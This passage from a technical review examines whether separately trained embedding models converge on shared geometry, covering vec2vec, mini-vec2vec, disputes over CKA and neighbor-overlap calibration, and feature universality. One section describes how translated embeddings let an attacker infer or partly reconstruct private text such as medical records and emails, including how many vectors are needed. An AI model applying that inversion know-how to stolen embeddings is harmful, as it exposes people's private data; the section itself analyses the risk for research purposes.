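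Small corpora also make embeddings less stable. Antoniak and Mimno found in 2018 that small changes to a corpus can change a word's nearest neighbors, so part of the mismatch between two languages could be sampling noise. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) attributes much of the mismatch between languages to small corpora and short training. Søgaard and colleagues' results partly support this, since shrinking the Wikipedia corpora to 1.1 million sentences lowered accuracy for Spanish from about 81 to 47 percent. Finnish is a possible counterexample, because a corpus of 1.7 billion words still gave an accuracy of zero, but the later success with Finnish suggests that the search caused that failure too.

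Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found a strong positive correlation between a word's frequency and how well its representations align across language models and text encoders. They interpret the weaker alignment of rare words as noise from scarce data.

However, more data may not remove all of the mismatch. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to the neighborhoods of different words and found that the maps varied between neighborhoods. A single linear map between languages is therefore an approximation, even when it translates well.

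### How vec2vec translates sentence embeddings

Sentences are harder to align than words because two collections of text may have no sentence in common, whereas two vocabularies mostly contain the same concepts. A sentence vector in one collection may therefore have no true counterpart in the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless learned to translate between sentence encoders without paired texts, using a method they call vec2vec. They presented the result as evidence for a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which the shared structure is close enough for a program to learn the translation without paired examples.

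The translator is a set of small neural networks. An input adapter $A_1$ or $A_2$ converts a vector from either encoder into a shared space, a common network $T$ processes it there, and an output adapter $B_1$ or $B_2$ converts it to the format of one of the encoders. Translation from the first encoder to the second, and reconstruction within the first, are

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1 .$$

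$F_2$ and $R_2$ do the same starting from the second encoder. Training combines four kinds of loss:

- Adversarial losses use discriminators to make translated vectors look like real vectors of the target encoder, and to make vectors from the two encoders look alike in the shared space.
- A reconstruction loss requires $R_1$ and $R_2$ to return the original vector.
- A cycle loss requires a vector translated to the other encoder and back to end where it started.
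- A geometry loss keeps the inner products among translated vectors consistent with those of the target space.

A translator could satisfy the adversarial losses alone by producing realistic vectors for the wrong texts. The cycle loss prevents the translator from merging different texts, but a reversible scrambling would still satisfy it. The geometry loss penalizes such scrambling because it changes which texts are similar. For one difficult pair of encoders, removing any one of the geometry loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space lowered matching accuracy from 91 percent to zero.

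### Results by model pair

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on vectors for two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. To test a translator, they encoded new texts with both models, translated one model's vectors, and checked whether each translated vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same text, out of 8,192 candidates.

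The five main encoders all produce embeddings of 768 numbers. GTE, E5 and Stella build on the language model BERT, GTR on T5, and IBM's Granite on RoBERTa. Each cell in the table gives the result from the first model to the second, then the reverse. The last column gives results for a simpler, linear method that *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) tested on the same encoders.

| Models | Raw vectors, matches (%) | vec2vec, cosine | vec2vec, matches (%) | mini-vec2vec, matches (%) |
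|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, GTR | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 100 |
| Granite, GTE | 0 / 0 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 95 / 95 | 98 / 99 |
| Granite, Stella | 0 / 0 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
| Granite, E5 | 0 / 0 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 98 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| GTR, GTE | 0 / 0 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 93 / 91 | 98 / 98 |
| GTR, Stella | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 96 |
| GTR, E5 | 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 84 / 82 | 98 / 96 |
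| GTE, Stella | 100 / 100 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GTE, E5 | 100 / 100 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Stella, E5 | 99 / 100 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The matching results are remarkable, since chance would give about 0.01 percent. The cosines are much less informative because, as with the image-text models, a component shared by all of an encoder's vectors inflates them. In translation from GTR to GTE, vec2vec's vectors had an average cosine of 0.87 with the true vectors. This is barely higher than the 0.85 for a baseline that returned weighted averages of GTE vectors and matched almost none of the texts.

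Training the translators was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between unrelated encoders for a fixed time, and only three reached 80 percent matching accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related encoders. Their main results come from the best of several attempts.

Translation to and from CLIP's text encoder worked less well. Translating from Granite, Stella and GTR to CLIP matched 35, 31 and 13 percent of texts, respectively, and translating in the opposite direction matched 72, 61 and 27 percent. With GTE and E5, at most 1 percent matched in either direction. CLIP learned from image captions, which differ greatly from search queries and encyclopedia articles, so its text vectors may really be arranged differently, but the unstable training could also explain the failures.

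A large difference in model size interfered less with matching. Between GTE and a Qwen encoder with 37 times as many parameters, 92 percent of texts matched in one direction and 88 percent in the other, though out of only 1,024 candidates.

The translators also lost accuracy on text unlike their training data. Between encoders from different families, they matched at least 80 percent of tweets in all but one case, but only 1 to 60 percent of medical records. GTE and E5 vectors for the same medical records matched 98 percent of the time without translation, but only 54 percent of the time after vec2vec translated the GTE vectors to E5. In that case, at least, the translator lost detail that the two encoders shared, so the low match rates don't necessarily mean that the encoders represent medical text differently.

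### A simpler linear translator

Dar replaced vec2vec's networks with a nearly orthogonal matrix. The method first subtracts each encoder's average vector, scales the results to length one, and groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters. It then matches the clusters by their pattern of similarities. If $S^A$ and $S^B$ hold the cosines between cluster centers in the two spaces, it looks for the reordering $\pi$ that maximizes

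$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} .$$

This is like identifying the cities on an unlabeled map from the distances between them. A single matching often contains errors, so the method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. It then describes each text by its similarities to all the matched cluster centers. Each text is paired with the average embedding of the 50 texts in the other space whose descriptions are most similar, and the method fits a rotation to these approximate pairs. Further rounds of matching and refitting improve the rotation.

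mini-vec2vec matched 96 to 100 percent of texts for every pair of models, using 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on a CPU. vec2vec needed up to two million texts and one to seven days on a GPU. Dar had to increase the number of clusters to 30 for GTR and GTE, and occasional runs on that pair still matched only about 90 percent.

This result is stronger evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's, because a near-rotation cannot reshape one space to fit the other. The near-rotation, found without paired data, is the text counterpart of the rotation Gupta and colleagues found between image-text models.

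The fit is still far from exact. With the average vectors removed, cosines between translated and true vectors were only 0.49 to 0.60 for encoders from different families (angles of about 61 to 53 degrees). Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so 0.5 is enough to pick out the right text from thousands. Matching can therefore be almost perfect even when two encoders place the same text considerably differently. Some of the gap may come from an imperfect map, which Dar didn't compare with the best rotation fitted to true pairs.

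Commercial encoders also appear to be related by linear maps, at least when researchers fit the maps to paired texts. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers on one model's embeddings and applied them to another's after a linear conversion. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 93.1 percent in one test with Gemini and OpenAI embeddings, and from 97.0 to 91.2 percent in another with Cohere and Gemini embeddings. Getting classifiers to agree on a few classes is much easier than finding individual texts.

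Aligning encoders without paired data has been harder when they take different kinds of input. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) tried three unpaired methods on separately trained image and text encoders, and all three did little better than chance. The paper concludes that the two geometries are not yet similar enough. That may be right, but one of the methods, Gromov–Wasserstein matching, also failed on the text encoders that Dar later aligned, so its failure alone is weak evidence that the image and text geometries are too different.

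### How independent the encoders are

The last three rows of the results table are poor evidence of convergence. GTE, E5 and Stella vectors match without any translation, which would be almost impossible if the three models had started from separate random weights. The models almost certainly inherited a common orientation, and probably much of their geometry, from the same pretrained BERT. Stella may be even less independent, because the paper that Jha and colleagues cite for it is about distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate others.

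*Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes a new model deliberately built on an existing model's text encoder to produce this effect. On ArguAna, a set of arguments with many near-duplicates, 92 percent of the new model's vectors were still closest to the old model's vector for the same text. Fitting a rotation raised this only to 95 percent.

The remaining seven pairs combine encoders from different families. Their raw vectors have cosines near zero, which is consistent with separate starting weights. These pairs include the two hardest for vec2vec, GTR with E5 and GTR with GTE, but mini-vec2vec matched at least 96 percent of texts for both.

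Jha and colleagues describe the encoders' training datasets as different but don't measure how much they overlap. Developers of text encoders tend to use the same public sources, such as Wikipedia, web crawls and standard question-answering datasets. The test texts come from Natural Questions, a popular training set for search models, so some of the encoders may have trained on them. Several of the encoders also share a contrastive objective. The results show that encoders can agree despite different architectures and random starting weights, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the data.

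The tests also used English text on both sides, taken from one collection. No test paired an English encoder with one trained only on another language, such as Finnish. In the main tests, the translator never received search queries from one encoder and medical records from the other, the kind of mismatch that made the search with word vectors fail. A cleaner experiment would use corpora with no documents in common and the same controls as the missing test for image collections. Conneau and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and news vectors came close to this for words, and the corpus made a difference there.

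### Recovering information about the text

Converting vectors creates the same privacy risk for text encoders as for image-text models. Programs such as Vec2Text, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) re-examined, reconstruct a text from its embedding, but they normally require access to the encoder. The attacker in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), for example, can submit any text to the encoder and collect the resulting vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

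vec2vec removes this requirement. Jha and colleagues translated vectors into a known encoder's space and compared them with the vectors of possible labels. For tweets with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct for 24 to 37 percent of tweets when the encoders came from different families. Using one encoder for both tweets and labels gave 24 to 34 percent, so translation cost almost nothing.

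Translated embeddings of medical records revealed less. For 9 to 36 percent of records, the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one, compared with 3 to 20 percent without translation and 76 to 100 percent with a single encoder.

They also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that as many as 80 percent of the reconstructions revealed information about the original. This standard was loose, because a reconstruction counted if it leaked anything at all. The program produced a fragment about "future transactions" and "John G" from an email to someone called John about a set of trades. Such fragments could expose a name or a subject, but they are far from readable copies of the emails.

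An attacker would also need many vectors from the unknown encoder. For GTE and GTR, vec2vec matched 81 percent of texts with 50,000 GTE vectors, but only 1 percent with 10,000. mini-vec2vec lowers the requirement to about 26,000 per encoder, though both encoders' vectors came from the same collection of texts. In the tests on tweets and medical records, the translator had already learned from both encoders' vectors for Natural Questions. An attacker who stole only a hospital's vectors would not have those, and would have to find a similar enough collection of medical text to encode with the known model.

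## Vision models and language models, and the dispute over the scores

Photographs and text differ far more than two image collections or two text corpora do. If a vision model and a language model still represent the same things in similar ways, the choice of training data may matter less than one would expect. Huh and colleagues reported such similarity in 2024 and found that it increased as models improved. Four studies from 2026 examined largely the same models and reached different conclusions about what this similarity means.

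### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues began by comparing only vision models. They used 78: the 60 contrastive encoders, all ResNets; 17 vision transformers, including some CLIP models; and one untrained network. They tested every model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks shared more neighbors with one another than weak models did.

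The weakest models probably include many trained on artificial patterns, and the strongest probably include many of the transformers, which share an architecture. The trend therefore doesn't show that contrastive encoders trained on different photographs become more alike as they improve.

The researchers compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They used an mKNN score with $k=10$, which measures how often the ten images closest to a given image have captions among the ten closest to its caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

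The overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, and better vision models also agreed more with language models. But the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that missing information accounts for part of the gap.

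Few of the models in this comparison were contrastive. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which learn by predicting the next word. The vision models were trained to classify ImageNet-21k, to fill in hidden parts of images, to match crops of the same image (DINOv2), or to match images with captions (CLIP). CLIP scored higher than the other vision models on agreement with the language models, but its training had pushed its image vectors toward the vectors of their captions. Its score fell after further training on ImageNet classification. CLIP's score is therefore poor evidence that training on images alone leads to representations like those of language models, and DINOv2 is a fairer test.

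### What unrelated models would score

Gröger and colleagues argued that model size can inflate such scores. Wider models have more numbers in each vector, which raises CKA even between unrelated representations. Deeper models have more layers, so a search for the best pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

The effect of width follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the other model's inputs. Let $K$ and $L$ be the two centered kernels for $n$ inputs. Averaged over all shuffles, $L$ becomes a matrix with one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else:

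$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{shuffled}}]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}L}{n-1}\Big(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

Multiplying this entry by entry with $K$ and adding up the products gives $\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L/(n-1)$. CKA divides by the sizes of the two kernels, so its average for shuffled inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{d_K\,d_L}}{n-1},\qquad d_K=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}.$$

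Shi and colleagues state this formula and call $d_K$ the effective dimension. It equals 300 if the points spread equally in 300 directions and not at all in the others, and it is lower if a few directions dominate. If both models have an effective dimension of 300, unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs have an average CKA of $300/1{,}023\approx0.29$. With 10,000 inputs, the average falls to 0.03.

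The chance level of mKNN, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on dimension. With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01, so an mKNN score of 0.16 is well above chance. A CKA score of 0.3, however, could be due to chance.

Width can also exaggerate real agreement. Gröger and colleagues analyze two random representations that share part of their signal and have a true CKA below 1. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the dimension grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. In very high dimensions, nearly all the vectors within each model are at right angles to one another, so the two kernels look alike whatever the inputs are.

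Depth affects the scores through multiple comparisons. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and the highest of their scores will usually exceed the average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs. In a simulation with pure noise, the highest CKA was clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

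### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times and recalculate the score each time. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only 5 percent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes $0.20/0.70\approx0.29$. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also take the highest score over all pairs. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation.

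They applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Agreement on neighbors still rose with size. A version of CKA that weights only nearby points but still uses their distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them. Video encoders and language models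 showed a similar pattern.

They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. That seems fair, because the main trend that Huh and colleagues reported was based on mKNN and survived, and they had already found little trend with CKA. The stronger claim that models are approaching the same kernel lost most of its apparent support.

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation for the effect of width. They propose that a representation is a sum of directions that stand for an object's attributes, and that a wider model has room to keep these directions closer to perpendicular. The attributes then interfere less with one another, which could make wide models genuinely more alike. Across 30 models, the attribute directions they extracted became closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw embeddings did not.

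They also doubt that calculations with random matrices apply to trained networks, whose representations are far from random. This objection doesn't affect the chance level, since the shuffling formula holds for any two centered kernels. Increasing the width could still raise both the chance level and the real agreement.

### What happens in a larger gallery

Koepke and colleagues accepted the neighbor scores but questioned what they measure when the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbors, is so small. With only 1,024 items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and the two models may agree because the gallery contains no better match. In a larger gallery, the vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

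They kept the 1,024 queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million items from LAION. With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k=1$.

The overlap expected by chance also falls, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale. An overlap this far above chance shows that the models have something in common, but more than 99 percent of the neighbors still differ.

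Pairs of models with the same modality kept much more of their agreement. As the Wikipedia gallery grew to a million items, the overlap for $k=1$ stayed at 0.59 to 0.62 between two sizes of OpenLLaMA and at 0.35 to 0.45 between two sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less than these pairs, but their overlap also remained fairly stable. The overlap never fell by more than half for any same-modality pair.

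The researchers also tested some simpler explanations for the decline. Choosing the best layers again for each gallery size made no important difference, and neither did using other vision or language models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but didn't prevent the decline.

The overlap was stable when the number of neighbors, $k$, stayed at one percent of the gallery's size, or 10,000 neighbors for a million items. The original score used about the same proportion, with ten neighbors out of 1,024. The trend with language-model capability also depended on $k$. In the million-item gallery, it disappeared for $k=10$ but returned for $k=10{,}000$.

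Koepke and colleagues use this point to answer the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement on broad categories, because the nearest one percent of a small and varied gallery is not a very local neighborhood. They add that the short Wikipedia captions limited the agreement that could be found. With longer generated captions for the same 1,024 images, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Global agreement can therefore remain high after calibration, even if its trend with model size disappears.

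### Whether the trend continues

Huh and colleagues expected agreement to keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and asked whether a line fitted to the original models could predict the overlap between newer models and DINOv2. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because their overlap had leveled off. Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning didn't change the result.

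The answer depends on how capability is measured. When the researchers used text prediction or HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the old trend partly continued among newer models, explaining 49 percent of the variation with text prediction and 30 percent with HellaSwag. These measures are closer to those in the original study. A language model can also improve at mathematics without learning more about what photographs show, so the trend's leveling off on reasoning tests is only modest evidence against convergence.

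Pairing each image with exactly one caption may also inflate the scores. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with several generated captions for each image and another with several generated images for each caption. Adding these alternatives lowered the standard overlap scores, but part of the drop comes from the measure. An image's nearest neighbor may now be another image of the same caption, while the text side has only one copy of that caption. A version of the score that accounted for this stayed stable.

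### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, where every photograph has a class label, to separate broad categories from detail. They generated long captions for the photographs and compared agreement between vision and language models with agreement between vision models. Vision–language pairs reached 83 to 92 percent of the level for vision pairs when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by RSA, which compares the order of all distances.

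Most of the agreement between the vision and language models lay in a few directions. When the researchers kept only the three directions with the most variance in each model, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, restoring them lowered RSA by at most 0.02, so the additional directions contain structure that models of the same modality share but that differs between modalities.

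Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organize the details differently. Their class-level results fit this conclusion less well, because vision–language agreement, relative to agreement among vision models, is almost as high within classes as between them. For the order of distances within a single class, vision–language pairs reached 77 to 85 percent of the level for pairs of vision models. For the arrangement of the classes themselves, RSA was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

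### Shared relations and shared distances

You et al. objected that the Aristotelian argument rests on comparing mKNN with CKA, which differ both in scale (local or global) and in whether they use distances. To separate the effects of these two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. One way to build the tree is to go through the possible links from shortest to longest and add each one unless it would close a loop. For $n$ inputs, each tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both models' trees, regardless of their lengths.

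All 204 vision–language pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size, even after calibration. The overlap also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to a global structure.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match. After rescaling each model's distances, they gave each shared link a weight of

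$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_1-\log d_2|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its lengths in the two models. A smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained, along with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent.

| Strictness $t$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbor agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
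| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The steep fall comes largely from the formula. At $t=0.1$, the remaining agreement is about what one would expect if every shared link differed in length by 10 percent. That is not a large mismatch, but distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be similar anyway, so it doesn't necessarily indicate close agreement. The trend with model size is more informative. It flattened at both the local and the global scale as the test became stricter. You and colleagues therefore argue that, at both scales, models converge on which inputs are related but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

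The attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues suggests why this might happen. Two photographs that share many attributes, such as a dog, a ball and a lawn, should be close in any good model. How close they are depends on how much weight the model gives each attribute. If interference and noise are small, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs lie within a certain similarity of each other, but not their exact distances. In a large gallery, many candidates will share about the same number of attributes with a query, so different weights could easily change which ten rank first.

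### How much of the tree is just nearest neighbors

Shi and colleagues replied that the spanning tree is less global than it seems. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each point to its nearest neighbor. If one of these links were missing, adding it would create a loop that includes a longer link from the same point. Replacing the longer link with the missing one would give a shorter tree, which is impossible because the spanning tree is already the shortest.

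These nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models' trees shared, and about 85 percent of each tree. Tree overlap therefore measures mostly the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$, which helps explain the very high correlation that You and colleagues found. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbors, also matched more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size, so the evidence for convergence at the global scale is weak.

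They also tested whether the models put all distances in the same order but on different scales. This would produce shared neighbors and trees with different lengths, as in their theory of two contrastive losses. If so, some increasing curve would turn one model's distances into the other's. In a typical pair, after a shift and rescaling, the best such curve removed at most about 0.1 percent of the remaining mismatch. Vision and language models therefore differ in the order of their distances, not just in scale.

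### Gallery size as a choice of scale

In a larger gallery, an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the same score tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues reported. They measured the effect for several kinds of model pair by enlarging a gallery of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 items. The slope in the table is the typical change in the logarithm of the overlap for each unit increase in the logarithm of the gallery size. The last column shows the change in overlap that this slope implies for the full 64-fold increase.

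| Pair of models | Slope | Share of overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| Small language models that differ in seed | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed number of neighbors tests finer detail in a larger gallery, and both groups found stable scores when the number grew in proportion to the gallery. A falling score alone doesn't show that agreement has collapsed, but the difference between the slopes means that a vision model and a language model lose agreement faster at fine scales than two vision models do.

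### Whether calibration can create its own trend

The last part of the dispute concerns the loss of the CKA trend. Shi and colleagues found that the calibration threshold follows the highest chance level among all the pairs of layers. The layers with the highest effective dimension produce that chance level, and they need not be the layers that agree best. A larger model can therefore score lower because one of its layers has an unusually high effective dimension.

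For example, suppose a small language model's highest CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.20. Its calibrated score is $0.20/0.80=0.25$. If a larger model's highest CKA is 0.45 and its threshold is 0.32, its calibrated score is $0.13/0.68\approx0.19$, which is lower than the small model's even though its raw score is higher.

This happened in real models. The table gives the average rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.

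| Language models | Parameters | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in the Pythia family, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at a fixed depth, either halfway through or at the last layer, the CKA trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that the trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues combined the layers, and that global convergence remains an open question.

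Their own evidence has weaknesses too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, although they had predicted that it wouldn't. Combining the layers before calibration is therefore not the whole explanation, and subtracting a chance level that grows with model size may reverse a trend by itself.

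Even the trend in shared neighbors can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling every vector to length one. For the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and mKNN at middle depth was 0.84 with this step and −0.92 without it. The chance level of mKNN is the same for every model, so chance can't explain this reversal. A few coordinates with extreme values may dominate the distances in some models.

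Shi and colleagues point to one result that favors some shared global geometry. A 2026 method by Schnaus and colleagues rotates image vectors onto text vectors without matched pairs. On a standard set of captioned photographs, about 15 percent of the candidates ranked ahead of the true partner on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and 0.06 percent for CLIP, which learned from matched pairs. The shared geometry is therefore enough to find roughly the right region, though rarely the right item. The method's success also depended more closely on a version of CKA without chance inflation than on mKNN.

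### What carries over to two contrastive learners

Most of these results are weak evidence about two contrastive encoders that take the same kind of input. A vision model and a language model differ in their training objective as well as their data, and a caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows. Two contrastive image encoders can receive the same photograph and be trained with the same loss. Low overlap between vision and language models therefore doesn't imply low overlap between encoders trained on different image collections.

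The same-modality comparisons are more relevant, but few of them isolate the training data. The DINOv2 models learned from one collection, and the two OpenLLaMA models came from one developer. DINOv2 and CLIP learned from different collections, but also with different objectives. Huh and colleagues cite an older experiment that varies the data more directly. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places, and the combined network still performed well. This shows that the two networks are compatible after fitting a simple layer, which is a weaker similarity than having the same distances or neighbors.

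The dispute over calibration is mainly about whether agreement rises with model size. For two contrastive learners trained on different datasets, the more important question is how their agreement compares with that of two learners trained on the same data. We can't infer that from the disappearance of the size trend after calibration.

The warnings about the scores do apply to contrastive learners. A CKA value needs to be compared with its chance level, especially when the encoders are wide and the test set is small. This is a minor concern for the contrastive encoders that Shi and colleagues trained on separate samples. Their outputs had 128 dimensions and the test used 2,048 images, so the chance level can't exceed $128/2{,}047\approx0.06$.

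Gallery size could matter much more. Among 131,000 images, the 71.5 percent overlap between those encoders would drop to about 69 percent if it fell as slowly as it did for language models that differ only in seed, but to about 30 percent if it fell as quickly as it did for pairs of released vision models. None of the four studies from 2026 measured how quickly overlap falls with gallery size for contrastive encoders that differ only in their seeds and training samples.

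## Whether individual features are shared

Neighbor overlap, CKA and rotations compare whole representation spaces. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, ask whether separately trained networks also contain the same features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a dog's head, that a network represents along one direction of its activation space and sometimes in a single neuron.

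In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The last claim is known as universality. If it holds, researchers can look in a new network for features they already understand, instead of studying each network from scratch.

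### Same geometry, different neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons, one for dogs and one for grass. A second model represents the same space rotated by 45 degrees. The table gives the activations of each model's neurons.

| Photograph | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Dog indoors | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Empty lawn | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Empty room | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

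The distances between the photographs are the same in both models, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes fitting leaves no mismatch. Yet neither neuron in the second model detects dogs alone or grass alone. One gives the same value for a dog on grass and an empty room, and the other's value depends only on how many of the two are present. Each has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both neurons in the first model, so there is no sensible way to pair the neurons across models.

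Features can also match when the geometry differs. If the second model instead kept the original neurons but tripled the activation of the dog neuron, each neuron would correlate perfectly with its counterpart, but the distances would change. Universality therefore requires every feature to have a counterpart, which similar geometry does not, but it allows the two models to give a feature different weight.

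Neurons inside a network may line up with individual features because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, and rotating the activations before this step would change the result. The final output of a contrastive encoder has no such step after it, so its individual coordinates need not match another encoder's even if the two have learned identical features.

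### What a rotation carries over

A known rotation makes up for much of this. A probe is a linear classifier that reads a property from a network's activations $x$ by computing $w^\top x$ for some weights $w$. If $Q$ rotates the first model's space onto the second's, then

$$(Qw)^\top(Qx)=w^\top x,$$

so the rotated probe gives the same answers. In the example, the dog probe has weights $(1,0)$ in the first model and $(0.71,0.71)$ in the second, where it gives 1 for both dog photographs and 0 for the other two.

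Concept directions and whole dictionaries of features carry over in the same way. If the first model's activations are sums of dictionary directions, $x=\sum_k z_k d_k$, then $Qx=\sum_k z_k\,(Qd_k)$. The coefficients $z_k$ are unchanged, so any labels a researcher has attached to the features still apply.

With a general linear map $A$, concept directions and probes need different conversions, $Ad$ and $A^{-\top}w$, just as image and text vectors did.

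Real models match only approximately. The best rotations between CLIP-type models achieved a cosine of about 0.9, which leaves 19 percent of each vector's squared length outside the predicted direction. The second model could lack a subtle feature with little effect on the fit, so a probe transferred from the first model still needs testing on the second.

### Matching neurons, rotations and linear maps

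Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared neuron matching with more flexible maps. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, varying only the random seed within each pair. For each layer, they looked for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons, the best rotation and the best linear map, then measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the other network's on held-out images.

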